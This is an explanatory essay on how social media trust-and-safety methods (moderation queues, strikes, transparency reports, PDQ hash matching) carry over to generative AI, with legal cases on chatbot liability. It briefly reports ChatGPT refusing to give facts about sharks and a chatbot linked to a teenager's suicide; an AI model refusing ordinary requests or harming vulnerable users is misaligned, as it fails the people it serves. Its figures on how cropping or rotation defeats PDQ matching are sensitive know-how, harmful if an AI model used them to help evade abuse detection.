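# What carries over from social media trust and safety to generative AI, and what does not

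## What do social media safety teams do, and what do their methods assume?

Trust and safety is the usual name for the teams and practices that online services use to set and enforce rules against abuse. The field developed around social media, where users upload material and the company decides what may stay, who sees it and what happens to the person who posted it. Most of the work is content moderation. *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, from the field's professional association (TSPA), describes this as reviewing user-generated content for compliance with a platform's policies. Companies that run generative systems (models and the products around them that produce text, images, audio or video on request) have since hired many of the same people and adopted many of the same methods. But a chatbot's answer is not user-generated in the sense that definition intends, and some methods built for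 uploads do not fit it.

Professional moderation in its present form dates from about 2010. At that time, Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook were deleting posts by hand using a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Willner began drafting "community standards" that eventually ran to hundreds of pages. Thousands of moderators, most of them employed by outside vendors, came to apply these standards. Facebook later added classifiers, which are models that score how likely content is to break a given rule.

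Companies were slow to share what they found. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, points out that Islamic State material had circulated for years before the industry set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist content. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, traces the 2018 backlash, or "techlash", to scandals over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of people's data, Russian meddling in elections, and users stirring up violence in Myanmar and Kenya, along with growing worry about children's safety.

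### One post, from upload to public report

Suppose a user uploads a video urging people to attack a named shopkeeper. Together, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have documented every step that follows. TikTok's account is in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, and Meta's is on its public policy pages.

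Safety teams need a written rule against incitement, worded so that a stranger can apply it a thousand times a day. Writing that rule is harder than agreeing that incitement is bad. In a Harvard talk that Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*, Willner recalled that when Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, the rules told moderators to remove a list of particular things and anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators promptly took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

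**Detection.** TikTok runs automated checks on a video before it appears, looking at images, audio, titles, descriptions and keywords. Some checks use hash matching, which compares the file's fingerprint with those of known harmful files. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), TikTok uses lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation. The shopkeeper video is new and matches nothing on the lists, so classifiers score it. If the score is high enough, the system removes the video automatically; if the score is uncertain, a person reviews the video; otherwise it goes live. TikTok states that in 2024 more than 96% of the content its automated technology removed came down before anyone had viewed it. This figure measures how quickly content was removed and doesn't count anything the automation missed.

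If the video goes live, viewers can report it in the app. TikTok also sends videos with high view counts to moderators, whether or not anyone has reported them, and gives hundreds of specialist organisations a separate reporting channel.

The **review queue** is the ordered list of flagged items waiting for a human decision. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that routes each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Reviewers once spent most of their time on user reports, many about trivial or harmless posts. Meta now ranks items by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A fast-spreading call to attack a real person would go near the top.

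Reviewers decide whether a post breaks a rule, and they do this less consistently than one might expect. Willner described asking 12 full-time Facebook staff, each with a year's experience of reporting CSAM, to separately sort material into what they would and would not report to NCMEC. They agreed about 40% of the time. Classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, so they pick up the same inconsistency.

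Language models are now taking over much of this step. In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian the change had been "a mess", with particular trouble in languages other than English. It also reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. Both accounts could be right, since the systems could do better on average and still do badly in particular languages.

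The most obvious action is to remove a post, but *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study of practitioners, also lists labelling it and limiting its spread. Teams need to escalate some cases, either to more senior or specialist staff or outside the company. TikTok reports sexual exploitation of young people to NCMEC, and it tells the police about specific, credible and imminent threats to life. The shopkeeper video might well qualify as such a threat.

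Facebook may penalise the uploader with a strike, a mark against the account that expires after a year. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties: a warning for one strike, loss of particular features from the second, a one-day ban on posting at the seventh and a 30-day ban at the tenth. A more recent page, Meta's *Disabling accounts*, allows the company to remove an account after five strikes. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, an account can be removed the first time it posts child sexual exploitation content. For less serious violations, a first-time offender can clear the strike by completing a short lesson. Millions of users have done so, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*.

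An uploader whose post is removed can appeal. If Meta finds that it made a mistake, it restores the post and erases the strike. TikTok sends appeals to human moderators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation was deleting accounts in error and that AI often handled the appeals too.

**The public record.** Finally, the company counts the case in a transparency report, a periodic public account of what it found and what it did. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts the items Meta acted on, the share it found before anyone reported them, and the appeals and restorations. It also estimates prevalence, the share of all views on the service that were of content that breaks the rules. The choice to count views goes back at least to Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018), which defined total impact as views of violating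 content multiplied by the impact of each view, but acknowledged that nobody could quantify the impact of each view.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year shows that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter. Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had earlier put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because precision is measured only against enforcement actions, and Meta takes no action on most posts. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, an error rate just under 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

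### Stricter rules for what the platform promotes

Platforms decide separately whether to leave a post up and whether to promote it. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, divides a platform into four layers: the stock of posts, the ranking of a user's feed, recommendations of unfamiliar material, and advertising. Companies intervene more readily when they choose what a person sees and when the potential audience is large.

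Under its *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020), Meta leaves some content on the site but does not recommend it, because recommendations reach people who never chose to follow the author. TikTok has a long list of material that it may host but keep out of its main feed, including some content about gambling and alcohol, and anything made by a user under 16. Advertising gets the strictest treatment. Meta checks advertisements before they run, usually within 24 hours, and its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* forbids even profanity. Many prohibited advertisements still get through. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them and nearly 13 million only after a report.

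Safety teams also began to look more at behaviour, which is harder to disguise than content. Early classifiers examined words and pixels, and abusers responded by misspelling slurs, putting text inside images and inventing new code words every week. Forum AI explains that a misinformation classifier might barely look at a post's content and instead use the speed and pattern of resharing. Linked accounts that post the same thing within minutes of each other can be detected whatever the text. The change was also politically attractive, because a company could say it was acting on how people spread a message and not on their opinions.

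The essay calls behavioural signals "far more reliable" but gives no measurements. Meta has since stopped using some of these signals to limit a post's reach. According to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, it dropped its guidelines for demoting posts with "suspicious virality" and for inauthentic sharing in July 2025. It still uses behaviour to find organised networks.

### The parts of a generative system

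A generative model learns from training data, such as text, images or recordings. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers then usually train it further on examples of answers they want and answers they do not want. When a user sends a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a picture, the model computes an output from the prompt and the weights rather than retrieving a stored answer. The same prompt can produce different outputs.

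People reach a model in three main ways, which differ in how much the developer can see. In the developer's own app, users generally have accounts, and the developer handles both prompts and outputs. Another business can also build the model into its own product through an API, in which case the developer may know the business but not the person typing. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see any of its use.

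The safeguards around a generative AI model resemble those on a social media platform. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model produces. Willner, who went on to run trust and safety at OpenAI, called these content moderation techniques wrapped around a model. He saw the same sorting problem in training, where somebody has to decide which answers count as good. A vague rule can lead a model to much the same mistake as a human moderator. When ChatGPT first came out, Willner said, it refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad.

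Forum AI wants developers to put most of their effort into training and to keep the output filter as a last resort. The company has a stake in that advice because it sells evaluations of model behaviour, but its description of current practice is still useful. It reports that most teams show the user the answer while the output check is still running.

### Five assumptions

Platform methods assume that **a stored item exists and the company can remove it**. A reviewer opens the shopkeeper video, the company takes it down, and if an appeal succeeds, the company restores it. A chatbot, by contrast, writes its answer as the user reads it. The company may keep a copy in a log, but deleting that copy doesn't undo what the user has already read.

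Platforms also assume that **harmful items will come back as copies**. When someone crops the shopkeeper video and posts it again, the platform can apply its decision about the original to that version and every later one. In child protection, the volume of circulating files is enormous. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, the channel for reporting apparent CSAM, in the last quarter of 2025. Meta says that over 2 million of them concerned photos and videos that users had shared or re-shared. That total does not separate familiar files from new ones, so it does not show exactly how much of the problem is repetition.

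Strikes, bans and lessons all assume that **the uploader is someone other than the company**, and that the company can correct or expel that person without changing the service. If the company's own model produced the material, banning the user who asked for it doesn't change the model. Legal liability is also less settled in that case.

**Other people see the item and can report it.** User reports matter less on the large platforms than they used to, because automated systems now find most of what the companies remove. But platforms also use audience data to decide what to review and to measure harm. TikTok sends videos with high view counts to moderators, Meta moves posts up its review queue when they are being shared quickly, and prevalence is the fraction of views that go to violating content. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only the user sees the answer, and that user may have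 wanted the harmful content.

The behavioural methods depend on **harm spreading through a network that leaves traces**. In late 2025 Meta broke up an Iranian operation in which "creator" accounts, some posing as political scientists, wrote the material and "amplifier" accounts spread it. The links between those accounts provided evidence that no single post could. Most exchanges with a chatbot involve one user and one model, with no resharing to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic look for coordination across accounts, as Forum AI acknowledges, but they have far fewer such signals than a social network does.

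## What changes when the company's own system produces the content?

Suppose the person who wants the shopkeeper attacked has no video yet and asks a chatbot to write a script for one. Before the request arrives, the company has no file, fingerprint or view count to check. The model's response depends partly on the prompt and partly on whether the developer trained it, months earlier, to refuse such requests.

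According to Forum AI, platform teams' natural first instinct is "guarding all writes", which means checking each post as the user creates it to decide whether the company is willing to host it. With a chatbot, however, the company's own system writes the content.

The essay's author thinks that when a company's own model produces the content, the stock of posts, ranking and recommendation are no longer separate layers, because the model handles all three in one reply. Its weights replace the stock of posts, choosing one answer replaces ranking, and an offer to help with something else is a recommendation. TikTok can host a gambling video and keep it out of the main feed. The closest a chatbot developer can come is to train a model to discuss gambling when asked but never bring it up.

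The safety team's question therefore changes from "should this stay up?" to "what should the system say?" Take a post that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine. A platform can remove the post, label it or show it to fewer people, but the text stays as the user wrote it. A model asked about the same medicine can give the right dose, explain the signs of an overdose or ask who the medicine is for. Forum AI, which sells evaluations of model answers, overstates the contrast when it calls the old decision "always binary", because platforms can also label posts or limit their reach. There is still a difference, because developers shape every answer their model gives, even when they don't mean to.

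Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared social media and generative AI on 21 features and found that they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to them, cover any subject and moderate content by methods that outsiders can't easily inspect. Appel concludes that the differences are mostly of degree, at least for regulation. Counting features can't settle that, because some matter far more than others. Many platform safety methods depend on connections between users, which social networks have and chatbots usually don't, so that difference matters much more to a safety team than the fact that both services let people communicate from separate places.

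Chatbots and platforms differ less in when they moderate than Appel suggests. Appel says chatbots moderate before the user sees anything and platforms mostly afterwards, but TikTok checks videos before they appear, and most AI teams show an answer while the output check is still running. Appel's point that users are less likely to notice moderation in a chatbot is more convincing. People can usually see that a platform has removed a post, but a model trained to steer away from a subject gives a different answer, and the user may never know that the developer intervened.

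### Where a company can act

*AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) lists several places where a generative system can be moderated: the model itself, filters added to it, rules of use, apps that other companies build on it, and sites that host it for download. The table sorts these options by what the company acts on.

| Control point | What the company can do | Nearest platform equivalent |
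|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave harmful material out before the model learns from it | None |
| Model behaviour | Train the model towards some answers and away from others | None for a single post; loosely, the design of ranking and recommendations |
| Input | Refuse a prompt, or use it to work out what the person needs | Checks on an upload; blocked search terms |
| Output | Stop or replace an answer | Removing a post |
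| Account | Warn, slow down or ban the user | Strikes and bans |
| Distribution | Decide who can get the model, and where its output can go | Limits on recommendation; decisions about what to host |

Social media has no real equivalent to shaping training data and model behaviour. Facebook can tell people what not to post, but it can't decide what they know or how they are inclined to answer a question. An AI developer can do both for its model, though imperfectly, and a change made in training affects answers to prompts that nobody on the safety team thought of. That is why Forum AI says "the real leverage" is in training.

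Input checks look more like social media moderation, and companies have repeated some of its mistakes with them. Gahntz recounts that the image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning words about the human reproductive system, so a user who typed "cervix" got no image. Forum AI accepts strict input checks for narrow products, such as a restaurant's support bot, which doesn't need to write screenplays. For general-purpose models, it would use the checks to give the model context, for example whether the person is asking as a professional or seems to be in distress. A prompt is only a request, and the same words can come from a nurse or from someone planning harm.

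AI developers can act against accounts much as social media platforms do. Appel suggests warnings and strikes for people who misuse a model, and slower service or extra safeguards for those who have tried to misuse it before. Extra safeguards go beyond the usual platform penalties because the developer can change how the system itself behaves towards one person.

Distribution covers two decisions, one of which is who gets the model. In 2022 the hosting site Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4Chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a far-right message board, because it could not find a way to restrict the model to research. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer also loses most of the other control points.

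The other decision is where the output goes, and social media moderation methods still apply there. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated of a politician discussing electoral fraud with a journalist. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue in *Moderating Synthetic Content* that developers will never stop all such material at source, because users get around safeguards, strip them out of downloadable models, or ask for openly fictional scenes that somebody later passes off as real. They want social platforms to apply their existing rules to whatever gets posted, whether a person or a machine made it. Once generated material is posted on a social network, it has an audience and a copy that can be removed, like any other post.

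### Who is liable for what a model writes?

When Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, Google had no uploader to blame, as a social media platform does when a user posts something offensive. Google faced accusations of political bias much like those Facebook had faced for years.

In the United States, this difference matters in court because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from legal claims over what their users post. It shielded AOL from liability for defamatory posts in 1997 (Fortune, 2025). The protection covers information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that helps to write something may lose its protection. Whether a model's output counts as another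 provider's information or the company's own speech is an open question, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Two rulings come close to a controlled comparison. On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two cases about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks, both covered in Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had created the content. In Bouck v. Meta, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tool had produced some of the text and images, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230.

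The Bouck ruling drew on a Reuters journalist's test of the tool, which Tushnet describes in the blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The journalist asked for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns, and the tool added lines the journalist had not typed, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg wrote that this language "was all Meta".

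In June Seeborg dismissed the Bouck plaintiffs' case anyway. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the dispute was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. He therefore did not have to decide whether Meta's tool had written the advertisements that fooled the plaintiffs.

Seeborg's March ruling could also make safety checks a legal risk. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud once its automated review had approved such obviously absurd advertisements. Meta might even have known as soon as a scammer typed the request. Tushnet objects on her blog that this penalises Meta for having automated review at all. If other courts adopt the reasoning, an AI company that runs every prompt through a classifier will face a serious legal risk.

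AI companies also have a serious argument for legal protection. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring, draws on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable for recommending Islamic State material, partly because its algorithm treated that material like any other content. But that case was about aiding terrorism and did not settle what Section 230 covers. The user's part in creating the output is a better argument for protection. Jess Miers, a specialist in internet law, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has taken reasonable precautions and the user deliberately gets around them. Goldman, a law professor, has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators.

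This argument is persuasive when somebody spends an hour tricking a model into writing a threat. It doesn't help a company whose model falsely says that a named person committed a crime, in reply to an innocent question about them. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* rejects a defense companies might raise, that a model only remixes what others have written, because people also build their sentences from words they have met before, and this has never excused them from libel.

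AI companies have tended to rely on the First Amendment instead. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared to distance the industry from Section 230 at a Senate hearing as early as May 2023. The best-known test of the First Amendment defence is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI and died by suicide.

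Precedent favored Character.AI. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a long line of cases in which courts threw out negligence and product claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. Character.AI also argued that its users have their own right to receive what the chatbot writes.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She found that the company had argued by analogy with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* stresses that her ruling on speech was limited to this stage. Forum AI describes her as ruling that the output was a product and not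 protected speech, which goes further than she did. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory.

On product liability, the judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in its design, not from ideas expressed in the conversations. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report harmful content. On that reasoning, a missing trust and safety feature can itself be the defect. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed either point.

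Treating output as the company's own doesn't make the company liable for every error. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers, which counted against any finding of negligence. But on 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, though he still has to prove his case.

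A German court went further and held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, because the summaries were Google's own content. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

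Lawmakers have begun to regulate the tool as well as the person who uses it. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 1 August 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. On 4 September, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that a judge had denied xAI's request for a second time (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge found that xAI had not shown immediate and irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). By then Grok had changed in Minnesota, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

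The White House would limit such state efforts. Its AI framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* examines where a duty to design a model safely ends and liability for someone else's conduct begins. A nudification request falls on that boundary because the user chooses the victim and the model makes the picture.

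Social media platforms are losing some of their own legal protection. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Techdirt considers this a severe loss because the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early. A Los Angeles verdict held Meta and Google responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. A chatbot company would struggle to make that argument because its own model produces the content.

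### Does the comparison with platforms hold?

Vykhrest, Appel and two members of Meta's Oversight Board all believe that AI companies should learn from social media. Much of what they want to carry over concerns how a company is run, and very little of that depends on having posts to remove. Vykhrest would put subject experts inside safety teams, build safety in from the start, publish failures, prepare for harms that nobody predicted and involve the people most likely to suffer them. Appel, who has worked on research projects with Meta, recommends independent oversight, access for researchers and more investment in trust and safety.

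The best argument for carrying over social media practices is that AI companies have little time to develop their own. Vykhrest points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that companies starting from nothing will repeat mistakes that platforms took years to correct. Napoli and Adi draw a harsher lesson from the same history in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, counting reliance on self-regulation among the failures of social media governance and arguing for a dedicated regulator.

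In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Oversight Board members Carozza and Nossel (2025) called AI content policies "paper-thin". Meta AI's use policy was just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of community standards for Meta's social networks, and OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers also write separate specifications of how their models should behave. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to a false or hateful answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human.

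They also insist that once a company has removed something for good reason, its chatbot must not generate it again. A platform can block many repeat uploads by matching them to a fingerprint of the removed content. But a model can word the same false claim in endless ways, so the developer has to change the model or block answers on the subject, including true ones.

Forum AI argues that the habit of removing content leads companies to focus on the wrong part of the system. It says that heavy input filtering repeats the old disputes over takedowns, and that if the output filter is catching a lot, something has gone wrong earlier. One reason to take this seriously is that a filter can block a bad answer but can't supply a good one. Someone who asks about suicide and gets only a refusal has received no help. But the failures that Fisher and colleagues list are also reasons not to depend on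 training alone, and a company can usually change a filter much faster than it can retrain a model.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Vykhrest's call to build safety in from the start is nearly the same as Forum AI's call to invest in training, and both Forum AI and Appel want outsiders to evaluate models. They disagree most over written rules. Carozza and Nossel want clear rules about specific kinds of harmful speech, though they don't think rules are enough. Forum AI thinks rules were the wrong approach even for social media. It prefers to ask, as its staff member Robbie Goldfarb suggests, whether an answer falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable in that context.

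But experts also disagree. Willner's experienced reviewers often disagreed even about what to report as CSAM, where one would expect far more agreement than on politics or medicine. Somebody would have to choose the experts, settle their disagreements and record enough of their reasoning for a developer to train a model on it, which would make Goldfarb's range of reasonable answers much like a written rule.

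## Where does hash matching still work, and where does it fail?

Reviewers' disagreements matter less in hash matching, because people decide about each file in advance and software only has to recognise it when it reappears. NCMEC analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, also has people grade every item. Of the 514,831 images and videos of abuse it assessed in 2025, 317,101 were new, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*.

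This checking is worthwhile because the same files keep returning. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and turned up more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. Of these, 13.9 million images and 7.3 million videos were unique, so more than half of the images and nearly three quarters of the videos were repeats.

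Few other harms have lists like this. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the UK's communications regulator, identifies shared databases for CSAM, terrorism and intimate images, but none for fraudulent advertisements or pictures promoting drugs. The terrorism database is much smaller than NCMEC's. It has 408,000 items, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

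### How PDQ compares two images

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which identifies one exact file. If somebody saves an image in another format, the hash changes completely and the match fails. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of what the image looks like, so it changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the image.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the standard perceptual hash in child protection, but Microsoft controls who can use it. Facebook published its own hash, PDQ, in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that a company can use such hashes to tell whether two files are similar without having the original image, which is important when the original is illegal to share.

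PDQ turns the picture grey, blurs it and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. PDQ keeps 256 of the broad patterns and turns each into one bit, which is 1 if the pattern's value is above the median of the 256 and 0 otherwise.

Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their fingerprints, a number known as the Hamming distance. With eight bits instead of 256, the fingerprints 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh places, so their distance is 2. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) uses real PDQ fingerprints to compare one image with four altered versions of it and with a different picture.

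| Compared with the original | Bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Compressed to 20% of the file size | 2 |
| Made 75% smaller | 10 |
| Noise added to 40% of the pixels | 14 |
| Cropped by 10 pixels | 18 |
| A different image | 120 |

Hash matching needs a limit on how many bits can differ between two matching fingerprints. Meta's documentation, as quoted in *pdq* (MatthewSH, 2026), a version of the algorithm for another programming language, recommends a limit of 31, about 12% of the bits. All four altered versions in the table fall within that limit, and the different image far exceeds it. The documentation also recommends discarding the fingerprint of any image with too little detail to produce a reliable one.

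Police and university researchers in Australia tested PDQ on harder cases in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019). They altered 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material and compared each altered copy with its original, using a threshold of 30. PDQ still matched 99.96% of the copies whose file format had been changed, but it missed just over half of those with a large opaque logo in one corner. Cropping was worse. Removing less than 5% of the picture could prevent a match, and at about 20% the copy's fingerprint differed from the original's almost as much as an unrelated picture's would. Rotating a picture by more than about five degrees had much the same effect.

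PDQ is good at matching images that have changed by accident as files move between apps, but poor at matching them after some simple deliberate edits. A company can address this by storing extra fingerprints for rotated and mirrored versions. But when Dalins and colleagues tested these extra fingerprints on cropped images, the closest one was still about 57 bits away on average, so the company would also have to raise its matching threshold to nearly 60 bits.

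### What a looser threshold costs

The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, or about 128, as two series of coin tosses would. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) checked this in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* with about 50 million comparisons drawn from a set of a million photographs. The distances clustered tightly around the halfway point, which they think Facebook probably intended, to keep false matches rare. With the recommended threshold of 31, unrelated pictures should almost never match.

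The margin disappears quickly, though, when a company compares many files with a long list. Suppose it checks a billion pictures against 12 million fingerprints, which makes 12 million billion comparisons, and every bit is as random as a coin toss. The company should expect no accidental matches at a threshold of 60, about 1,500 at 70, and about 11 million at 80. A safety team that loosens the threshold gradually might therefore see no harm until false matches suddenly far outnumber real ones.

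Real pictures are less random than coin tosses. Portraits, for example, tend to show a head and shoulders against a plain background, and Dalins and colleagues found signs of such shared patterns in their fingerprints, so false matches would start at a lower threshold than this calculation suggests.

Whether a false match is a problem depends on what the company does with it. A person who reviews the match first loses only a few seconds, but if software acts on it alone, the mistake affects an innocent user or an investigator.

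### Uploads, training data, copies and new images

Hash matching works on **files that users upload to a model** almost exactly as it does on social media. When a user sends a picture for the model to describe or change, the company can check it against a list before the model processes it. The company can also link the file to the user's account. Amazon's Bedrock, which gives other businesses access to AI models, checks for known CSAM and rejects and reports any match.

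These checks matter because many offenders start from an existing picture. NCMEC counted more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who uploaded a file and added a text prompt to try to generate CSAM, and more than 145,000 of users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file without a text prompt. The figures don't show how many of those files were already on a list of abuse images. Such a list also doesn't protect a teenager whose classmate uploads an ordinary school photograph to a "nudify" app, because the photograph wouldn't be on it.

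Companies can also use hash matching to check **training data**. Developers collect huge numbers of pictures, many from the public web, and can remove known abuse images before training a model. A model trained on such images might become better at sexualising photographs of real children or generating new abuse images.

Most large developers say they scan their training data for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, reports that Google and OpenAI said they had found possible CSAM in their scans and reported it. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, said there had been "a big shift" over the previous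 year in companies asking for help with cleaning their data sets. But hash matching can find only images that are already on a list, so other abuse images stay in the data unless the developer has another way of finding them.

**Generated images that circulate as copies** can also be caught by hash matching, because PDQ works from pixels, whether a camera or a model produced them. NCMEC's Take It Down service covers both real and generated pictures. A person who was under 18 in an explicit picture can ask for a fingerprint of it, which NCMEC passes to participating platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

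Hash lists are hard to keep up to date with generated images, because one person with an image generator can produce a hundred different pictures in an evening, and each needs human review and its own entry. Most of that work achieves nothing if the pictures never circulate.

**A newly generated image** can't be on a list of known images, and PDQ can't match it to a listed image just because both show similar content. PDQ records where a picture is light and dark, not what it shows, so the hashes of two images of the same abuse with different compositions differ as much as those of two unrelated photographs. A hash check on a model's outputs would catch only near-copies of known images. For new images, NCMEC's *Prevention in Generative AI Services* recommends classifiers.

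Hash matching helps even less with text. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) uses a version of perceptual hashing for text to find copies of attackers' manifestos, which sympathisers share as PDFs with few changes. But *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) reports that the forum's database held about 200 text items, compared with about 370,000 images and videos. Chatbots vary their wording, and users can easily reword their requests. Matching might catch someone who pastes a known manifesto into a chatbot, but it won't catch a new one that the chatbot helps to write.

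### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models. Its software compared them with a database of known abuse images, removed any matches and reported them to NCMEC through an account called Amazon AI Services. The account filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025, about 380,000 of them in the first half of the year. The 2025 total was roughly one in twenty of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

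None of these reports from Amazon was any use to investigators. An ordinary report from a social network identifies an account and often includes the file and a location. Amazon's identified no account, because the pictures had come from the web and not from a customer. They also left out the picture, its fingerprint and where Amazon had found it, so NCMEC couldn't ask a website to take it down. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had been "really clear" with Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". She criticised them publicly even though Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

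In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the new channel's reports would not contain enough information to act on, because the data came from third parties. It had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not "dilute" its others. Amazon also said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives.

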